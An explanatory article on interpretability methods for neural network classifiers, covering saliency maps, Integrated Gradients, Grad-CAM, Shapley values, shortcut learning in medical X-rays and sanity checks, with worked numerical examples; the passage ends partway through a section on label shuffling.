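# Saliency maps, concept probes, adversarial examples and influential training data as explanations of neural network predictions

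## What does it mean to explain a network's prediction?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of arithmetic steps. Programmers choose the form of those steps, but most of the numbers in them come from training on examples, so even the people who built a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in explainable AI, which many of them call interpretability, have developed methods for finding out after training, and these are known as post hoc explanations. Saliency maps mark the pixels or words that mattered to a prediction. Researchers who study features and concepts look for recognisable patterns inside the network. Adversarial examples are inputs with a small, often invisible change that flips the answer. Influence scores estimate how much each training example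 contributed to a prediction.

### What a trained image classifier computes

An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the 50,176 grey values of an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers x into h = f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and f is the non-linear function. Many image networks apply the same few weights to every small patch of the picture, so an early activation depends on one patch and may respond to an edge there. Deeper layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

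The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a network with five classes gives the logits 0.1, 0.4, 1.2, 3.1 and 1.0, the fourth class receives a probability of about 0.72.

Training sets the weights. For each training image, the computer calculates a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.33 if the fourth class is correct and 2.23 if the third is. The computer then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This process, called gradient descent, is repeated over the training images many times. The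 loss measures only how well the network predicts the labels, so any pattern in the images that helps predict them will lower it, even one unrelated to bones or lungs.

Nobody can follow a neural network's calculation by eye. *Neural Network Interpretation*, a chapter of an online textbook, puts the number of operations behind a single prediction in the millions. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 parameters, which is no longer large. All of these numbers can be inspected, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that writing out the full chain of functions would explain any prediction completely but be of no use to a person. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly all of the calculation, and it is hard to know whether the part it keeps is the part that mattered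 to the prediction.

### Four questions about one X-ray

Suppose that a network grades knee X-rays for arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). According to *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs for Five-Year Prediction* (2026), the grade combines joint-space width, bony outgrowths, alignment and other signs into a single number, and automated classifiers increasingly assign it. Suppose also that many of the network's training images came from a surgical hospital that sees mostly advanced cases and prints its initials in the corner of every X-ray. The initials therefore correlate with grade 4 in the training data, and the network has learned to rely on them. When a patient with mild wear is X-rayed at that hospital, the network predicts grade 4.

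The tag is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Here the word means the signal such a rule depends on, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which opens with a very similar story about a knee X-ray and a hospital tag, adds that only someone who knows the subject can decide whether a signal has such a connection. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists chest drains as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung. The drain is the treatment, so a network that looks for drains will miss the patients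 who still need one.

A doctor who doubts the grade can ask four questions about it. The first is which pixels mattered. A good saliency map for this network would be bright over the initials and dark over the joint. The second is which internal features or concepts were involved. Perhaps a unit in a middle layer responds to printed letters, and its activation raises the logit for grade 4. The third is which small change would flip the answer. Painting over the initials might lower the grade to 1, but so might adding a faint pattern of noise across the whole image, though it is much harder to learn anything from the noise. The fourth is which training images led the network to rely on the initials. These should be the images of tagged, severely arthritic knees from the surgical hospital.

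These answers do not replace one another. A saliency map marks a region of an image, but a network could rely on that region for several reasons. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered parts of medical images and tracked how networks' performance changed, warns that a network for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature. A list of influential training images leaves even more open, because a doctor who sees twenty images of severely diseased knees from one hospital may well notice the disease before the initials marked on the images.

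### Use and presence

All four questions are about what the network uses. A network uses a property for a prediction if an intervention on that property would change the output. An intervention is a deliberate change to the property that leaves everything else the same as far as possible. The output should include the logits as well as the predicted class, since the initials might raise the score for grade 4 without making it the highest.

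Adebayo and colleagues turn this into a number, which they call the spurious score. Take images that have no tag and that the network does not place in the class associated with the tag. Paste the tag in. The score is the share that now moves into that class:

score = P( prediction for x with tag = grade 4 | prediction for x without tag ≠ grade 4 )

If the knee network changes its prediction to grade 4 for 920 of 1,000 such images, its score is 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues treat a network as dependent on a signal when the score is above 0.85, and as normal when the score is below 0.1 for every signal and class they test.

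Researchers can also intervene on properties more complicated than a tag. The study that introduced *RoentMod*, a model that edits chest X-rays, used it to add signs of one disease to scans that had shown none, and measured how much existing classifiers changed their predictions for other diseases. Researchers can also intervene on the activations or the training data instead of the image. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) describes influence scores in terms of an intervention on the training data, asking what the model would have done without certain data.

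An image can have a property that a network doesn't use, and much confusion about explanations comes from failing to distinguish presence from use. Zech and colleagues, for example, studied pneumonia using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where pneumonia was far more common (34.2% of images against 1.2%). They trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the test images from either place. Part of the signal was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. This shows that the image contains information about which hospital it came from, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses that information.

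To test that, they intervened on the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split of cases between the hospitals. All five sets contained traces of the hospital that a network could learn. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia in the training data, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, where it had not been trained. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but only 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana's figures are imprecise because it contributed just 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap is much too wide to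 be an accident of sampling, and it shows that the networks used the hospital when doing so helped them predict pneumonia.

The same distinction applies inside the network. Researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a layer's activations. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, note that a network may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it remains unclear how to establish whether the network uses this information. A successful probe cannot show whether it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports tests on artificial data in which probes read a property from the activations with high accuracy although the task did not require it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore remove the property from the activations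 and observe how the output changes.

The "suitable" condition in the definition is hard to meet, because removing one feature can introduce other changes. Painting a black rectangle over the initials, for example, removes them but also adds a rectangle to the image. Elazar and colleagues met the same problem with activations, where any alteration may do damage, so they compared each removal with the removal of an equal number of randomly chosen directions. They also had to allow for the chance that removing one property had removed others correlated with it.

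Redundancy causes the opposite error. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray from NIH into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If the metal token were covered, the hospital could still be identified from other regions. If the prediction stayed the same, that would show that the network did not need the token for it, but not that the network was ignoring the hospital.

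### Faithful and plausible, local and global

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network does, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. In the invented case, the network relies on the initials, so a map that highlights the narrowed joint would be plausible but unfaithful, while the faithful map would highlight the initials and look like a malfunction. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the network has good medical grounds for its answer, so if the grounds are bad, a faithful explanation should show them.

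Asking radiologists to rate the maps therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not test it either. To show why, they invent a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was arbitrary.

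Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it will diverge from the network's calculation for some inputs, and a determined critic can always find such inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given network, task or region of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of explanations that describe a language model's internal states in words, adopts this view. It proposes using each explanation to predict what the model would do under an intervention, then giving the explanation credit in proportion to the number of predictions that come true.

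A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as this patient's grade 4. A global explanation, such as "printed initials raise the score for grade 4", concerns a whole class or the network's behaviour in general. Most saliency maps, adversarial examples and influence scores are local, while tests for named concepts often cover a class. It is easy to make mistakes when drawing global conclusions from local explanations. For example, if someone checks the knee network on fifty X-rays from other hospitals, where the images have no tag, none of the explanations will include a tag, and they may conclude that the network is sound.

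### Testing without an answer key

We can check a network's predictions by counting how often they differ from a radiologist's grades of the test images, but we seldom have a similar reference for checking explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the ground truth for faithfulness an open question and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness until someone has solved it. Researchers who follow that advice can still devise tests that a bad explanation should fail.

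The easiest way to test an explanation is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network had learned, and compute the explanation again. If a saliency map still outlines the knee in an image as neatly as before, the outline came from the image and the method, so it cannot be evidence about what the network learned. Passing this test is a much weaker result than failing it, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them.

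Another approach, which Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, is to delete what the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. But an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may change the output. Some researchers therefore also delete the highly ranked pixels from every training image and train a new network on what is left. If the new network does much worse, the deleted pixels carried information that the remaining pixels could not supply. This result is about the data and the new network, and only indirectly about the original one.

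The remaining way to know what a faithful explanation should show is to plant a shortcut in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group, trained a network on them, and confirmed with the spurious score that it depended on the tag. But a pasted tag is compact and easy to see, while the traces that revealed the hospital in the chest X-rays were spread over most of the image. A method that finds the tag every time might still miss those traces.

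## How is a saliency map computed?

A saliency map of the knee X-ray contains 50,176 scores, one for each pixel, which together should account for a single number, usually the logit for grade 4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that there are far more unknowns than known values, so many different sets of scores fit the same prediction. Every method therefore needs its own definition of importance, and two methods can give different maps for the same network and image. Some methods work backwards through the network from the logit to the pixels, which requires access to the weights. Others only change the image and record how the output changes.

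### The gradient and its noise

In a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the weight wᵢ shows how much the output changes when pixel i changes. A deep network is not linear, but a linear formula approximates it near any one image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this approximation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the image x₀:

F(x) ≈ F(x₀) + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ at x₀

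One backward pass computes every gᵢ. This is the same calculation as in training, except that it differentiates the logit with respect to the pixels instead of the loss with respect to the weights. The score of a pixel is |gᵢ|, or in a colour image the largest of the three absolute values for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. The winner's error was 29.9% and theirs was 46.4%, a fair result for a network whose training labels didn't include object locations.

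A high score means that a slight change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. The score measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution because the logit may be very sensitive to a pixel whose current value adds nothing to it.

Plain gradient maps also look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The network may really depend on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the static is faithful. Or the gradient may fluctuate so much with small changes to the image that its value at any single image means little. They had some evidence for the second explanation. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice, and the gradient at one pixel changed considerably, although the network classified every version correctly.

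Their remedy was to average the map M over many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that adding noise to a nearly white pixel can push it beyond white, so some of the averaged gradients come from images that could not exist. This adds noise of its own, and in a simple experiment it affected almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion as high as 12.6%. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. A smoother map is easier to read and therefore more plausible, but that doesn't make it more faithful.

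The same scores can produce different pictures depending on how they are drawn. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped them at the 99th percentile. They also got clearer pictures for photographs by discarding the gradients' signs, which can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. If a network recognises balls, for example, brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the score, while brightening a dark ball on a bright background lowers it. On a medical image, a doctor may need the sign because it separates evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

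### From sensitivity to contribution

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value, aᵢ = xᵢgᵢ, is the easiest way to turn sensitivity into contribution. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output, so Σᵢ xᵢgᵢ = F(x). The same is true of a network built from weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, as long as no layer adds a constant (a bias). Doubling the brightness of the image then doubles the output. Most networks have biases, so part of the output remains unassigned.

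Multiplying the gradient by the image makes the map sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white in the photograph will produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always scores zero, so when a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball.

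Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) approaches the problem as one of bookkeeping. It begins with the whole logit at the output, and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. In the variant called LRP-ε, unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation, wᵢⱼ its weight into unit j of the layer above, zⱼ the total input to unit j, and ε a small number that prevents division by zero. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to a total of 3, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2.

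In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this among several equivalences between apparently separate methods. If the relevance of unit j is its activation times its gradient, aⱼgⱼ, as it is just below the output, then aⱼ and zⱼ cancel in the formula, because an active ReLU unit passes on its input unchanged (aⱼ = zⱼ). This leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, where the sum is the gradient at unit i, and the same step then applies to the next layer down. With biases or other LRP rules, the equivalence no longer holds, and the result can depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives two small networks that produce identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP scores.

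### Discarding the negative signals

Other researchers modified the backward pass to get clearer pictures. At each ReLU unit, a rule determines whether the signal passes back through. Suppose three units had inputs of 2, −1 and 3 on the forward pass, and gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 arrive from the layer above. The ordinary gradient blocks the second, because that unit was off, and passes 0.5, 0 and −0.2. The deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), blocks negative signals whether or not the unit was on, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules into Guided Backpropagation, which passes 0.5, 0 and 0.

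The resulting pictures are crisp, with clear outlines of eyes and ears. However, Springenberg and colleagues note that the method computes an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one, so its values no longer measure how the output would change. The method also removes evidence against the class. In the knee network, a wide joint space that lowered the score for grade 4 could disappear from the map. The outlines may also have little to do with the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

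### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer (the kind that works patch by patch). This layer contains a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose it because its features are complex enough to match parts of objects and still have positions in the image. The method first averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map Aₖ, giving one weight per map:

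αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j), where Z is the number of positions

It then adds up the maps with these weights and keeps the positive part:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose the knee network had only two feature maps, one for printed letters with a weight of 0.5 and one for smooth bone edges with a weight of −0.2. Where the letter map has a value of 4 and the edge map has a value of 1, the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where the letter map is 0 and the edge map is 5, the sum is −1 and the saliency map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these positions probably belong to other classes.

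In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the image by interpolation. On a 224-pixel X-ray, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the initials might fill only a cell or two. The smooth glow in published figures comes from the enlargement. To recover detail, they also multiplied the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation map, which they call Guided Grad-CAM. Its fine lines have the same drawbacks as Guided Backpropagation.

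Averaging the gradients also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, even though the network may use the feature in only one place. If an X-ray has the hospital's initials in one corner and an unrelated "L" for "left" in another, and the network uses only the initials, Grad-CAM may highlight both. An older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), doesn't have this problem, but it works only for networks that average each feature map and feed the averages directly into the final layer. In those networks, a feature's position doesn't affect its weight, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM.

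### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

The gradient can be zero at exactly the feature that determined the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output has saturated, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet x is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The same might happen in the knee network. If the initials have already pushed the score for grade 4 to its maximum, printing them slightly darker or lighter doesn't change the score, and a plain gradient map could be blank over the initials even though they were the only thing that mattered.

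Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

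It is no accident that the numbers match. As α increases, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, and adding up a rate of change gives the total change. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It can also be used to check the computation, because a computer has to approximate the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. If the gradient at the corner counts as zero, 20 equal steps in the example put nine points on the slope and give an attribution of 0.9, and 200 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

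Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Another method changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over both orders, which gives each input ½. Both results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues generally prefer Integrated Gradients, but concede that the choice between these two results is somewhat subjective.

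Better evidence for Integrated Gradients comes from a case where its results could be checked independently. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although their neighbours differed. This prompted an inspection of the network's design, which confirmed that all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically, because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

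### What the baseline does to the map

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value as the baseline always receives zero. With a black baseline, black pixels receive zero however much the network depends on them being black. This matters for knee X-rays, where the gap between the bones is dark and its width affects the grade.

Consider a toy network with two pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One lies in the hospital's white initials and the other in the gap. The logit for grade 4 is F = 2 × letter + 3 × gap, because a bright pixel in the gap would mean that bone had taken its place. In this X-ray the letter pixel is 1 and the gap pixel is 0, so F = 2. For a linear function, Integrated Gradients is simply the weight times the distance from the baseline:

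| Baseline | Letter pixel | Gap pixel | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1 | −1.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | −3 | 2 − 5 = −3 |

Every row uses the same network and X-ray and satisfies completeness, but the initials receive all of the attribution with the black baseline and none with the white one. Each row correctly describes a comparison with a different baseline, so readers can't properly interpret a map published without its baseline.

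Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and contains no signal. For photographs, a black image usually meets both conditions, but so does an image of random noise. They prefer black partly because it may give cleaner pictures. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average image, a blurred copy of the input, and images drawn at random from the training data. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines, the attributions add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines. Averaging over many baselines means that no shade automatically gets zero attribution wherever it appears, but the result still depends on the choice of images.

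### Methods that only query the network

Anyone who can run a network can explain its predictions by changing the input, without access to the weights. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one part of the image, records the drop in the output, and then moves the cover to the next part. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* also used this method. The score of region i is F(x) − F(x with region i covered). Occlusion intervenes directly on the input, but it fails when regions duplicate each other. Suppose the hospital prints its initials in two corners and either copy alone is enough for grade 4. Covering either copy by itself leaves the prediction unchanged, so both receive a score of zero.

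Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every combination of regions. Let v(S) be the output when only the regions in the set S are present. The value of region i is its average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the n regions:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

In the two-corner example, whichever copy comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. The values add up to v(all regions) − v(no regions), so they also satisfy completeness. With 50 regions there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to evaluate, so a practical method such as SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample.

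The formula also doesn't define what it means for a region to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common answers. One replaces the absent regions with baseline values or with material from other images, which can produce images unlike any in the training data. The other predicts what the absent regions would probably contain given the regions that are present. This keeps the images realistic, but it can credit a region the network doesn't use because that region predicts one it does use. In the knee data, severe disease and the initials occur together. If only the diseased joint is present, the method predicts that the initials are probably there too. For a network that depends only on the initials, the expected output therefore rises and the joint receives credit.

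LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and switches random selections of them off. It then finds the linear formula that best predicts the network's outputs from which superpixels were on, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original:

minimise Σ_z π(z) [F(z) − c₀ − Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ]²

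Each zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is on and 0 if it is off, and π(z) is the weight of that version. The coefficients cᵢ are the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues object that if all the versions are too close to the original, they may lie on the flat part of a saturated function, where LIME fails in the same way as the gradient. RISE covers the image with random masks and adds the masks together, weighting each by the output it produced, so it doesn't need to fit a formula (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026, *Learn to Rank*).

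### Patches, tokens and attention

Transformers, the design behind most language models and many recent image models, divide their input into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a square patch in an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens if each patch is 16 by 16 pixels. The methods above still apply, but the pieces are larger. Schinagl and colleagues note that query methods designed for image transformers usually cover or remove whole patches, so their maps are as coarse as the patches until software enlarges them.

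Text needs a further step because a word can't be changed slightly. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and researchers compute gradients for those numbers and add up the results for each token. As a baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zeros can reasonably stand in for an unimportant word. They tested this on a network (not a transformer) that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. "How many" received credit for predictions of a number, as expected, but "charles" received credit for a prediction of yes or no. Replacing the name and running the network again would show whether the prediction depends on the name.

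In a transformer's attention layer, each token collects information from the others: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information from token j and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A token's contribution depends on both its weight and its v, so the weights alone are not attributions, though many people have displayed them as if they were. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a v of zero contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a v of 20 contributes 2. The weights are also the same whichever class someone wants to explain, so they can't be used to distinguish evidence for grade 4 from evidence for grade 1. By the later layers, each position contains a mixture of many tokens, and information also travels along connections that skip the attention layers. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar point about an earlier kind of network, the LSTM, in which attention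 is only one of several routes from an input word to an output word.

Attention rollout deals with the mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers together, which traces routes from the last layer back to the original tokens. The result still does not depend on the class. Other methods extend relevance propagation to attention layers. The output of such a layer is a product of weights and values, which both depend on the input, so a rule has to split the credit between them. One rule treats the weights as constants, which makes the layer linear but gives no credit to whatever caused the network to attend to a token. Transformer Attribution combines LRP-style rules with gradients, so its maps do depend on the class. Schinagl and colleagues caution that methods of this family may still under-represent the routes that bypass attention.

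### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the older methods are still in use. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey centres on Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and LRP, and researchers still compare new methods with plain gradients and RISE. A newer approach is to train a second network to produce the map in a single pass. Schinagl and colleagues train theirs on the results of covering and uncovering parts of the image in the order that the map ranks them, so this slow step is needed only during training.

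The other recent development is to search directly for the regions that decide the answer. Fong and colleagues had already looked for the smallest region with the greatest influence on the output. Current search methods divide the image into a few dozen superpixels and look for a set that is enough to produce the answer alone and whose removal destroys it. If p is the probability of the class, the value of a set S is

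G(S) = p(only S visible) + 1 − p(S covered)

A greedy search tries every superpixel, keeps the one that raises the value most, then repeats with the rest. This ranks the superpixels, and the first few together determine the network's prediction. But the number of trials grows with the square of the number of superpixels.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by testing most regions less often. Each phase begins with a scan of all the remaining regions, and the one with the largest gain becomes the anchor. The algorithm puts regions whose gain is a large enough fraction of the anchor's into a pool, discards those with a very small gain, and leaves the rest for the next phase. It then takes a window of the most promising regions in the pool (16 in the experiments with 50 regions), retests some of them because the chosen set has changed, and accepts or postpones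 each. When the gains fall too far below the anchor's, it starts a new phase.

The comparison used 5,000 images that the image model CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified correctly. The main measure was the insertion score, which is the average probability the model gives the class as regions of the image are added back to a blank image in the order the method ranked them. Greedy search scored 0.82 with about 1,736 runs of the model per image, and PhaseWin scored 0.80 with about 872. RISE scored 0.64 with 5,000 runs, the plain gradient 0.44 and Integrated Gradients 0.42. The gap between PhaseWin and greedy search was larger on a different version of CLIP, where PhaseWin scored 0.60 and greedy search 0.65.

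The search's lead over the gradient methods should be discounted somewhat, because the search chooses regions by the network's output when they are visible and when they are covered, which is almost what the insertion score measures. Gu and colleagues are therefore partly testing how well each method optimises that score. It is still useful to know that a few regions are enough to reproduce a prediction, because this is a fact about the network that anyone can check by running it on those regions.

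A small decisive set may be one of many. Suppose that 36 regions of a chest X-ray each reveal the hospital, much as in the images that Zech and colleagues studied, and that a network predicts the hospital with certainty from any one of them but never when all 36 are covered. The first region chosen raises G by 1. The next 34 add nothing, and the last adds 1, because only then does covering the chosen set stop the network from predicting the hospital. Someone who stops at the smallest sufficient set will see a single bright region and could easily conclude that the network ignores the other 35.

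## Do saliency maps follow the network or only the image?

A saliency map should change when the network changes and stay the same when the network's behaviour stays the same. Several popular methods fail to meet one of these requirements, although researchers disagree about how much a failure proves.

### Replacing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network's weights. They used Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working towards the pixels. After each step they recomputed the map for the same photograph and compared it with the original.

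Their main measure of similarity, Spearman rank correlation, compares how two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps by brightness, contrast and pattern. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. Every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a high score indicates a real resemblance.

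The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the learned weights, so both methods passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem in a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with random weights, so the map could not show what the network had learned.

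Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but when the signs were kept, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The result occurs because both methods multiply a gradient by the image, or by the difference between the image and a baseline. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 5, and the gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in one random network and −1, −1, −1 and 1 in another. The products are 0, 0, 4 and −5 for the first network, and 0, 0, −4 and 5 for the second. All the nonzero scores have opposite signs in the two maps, but the maps look identical if only absolute values are shown. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found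 that the image dominated the product, especially when much of the image was zero.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomization test depends on how researchers treat the signs of its attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, showing that it passes if the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that the maps then depended on the weights. But without that step the method lacks completeness, meaning that the attributions no longer add up to the change in the output.

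### Shuffling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues changed the training labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels of two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), so that an image of a 0 might have the label 7. They then trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images the networks did no better than guessing. A map that explains how digits relate to their labels should look different for a network that never learned that relation.

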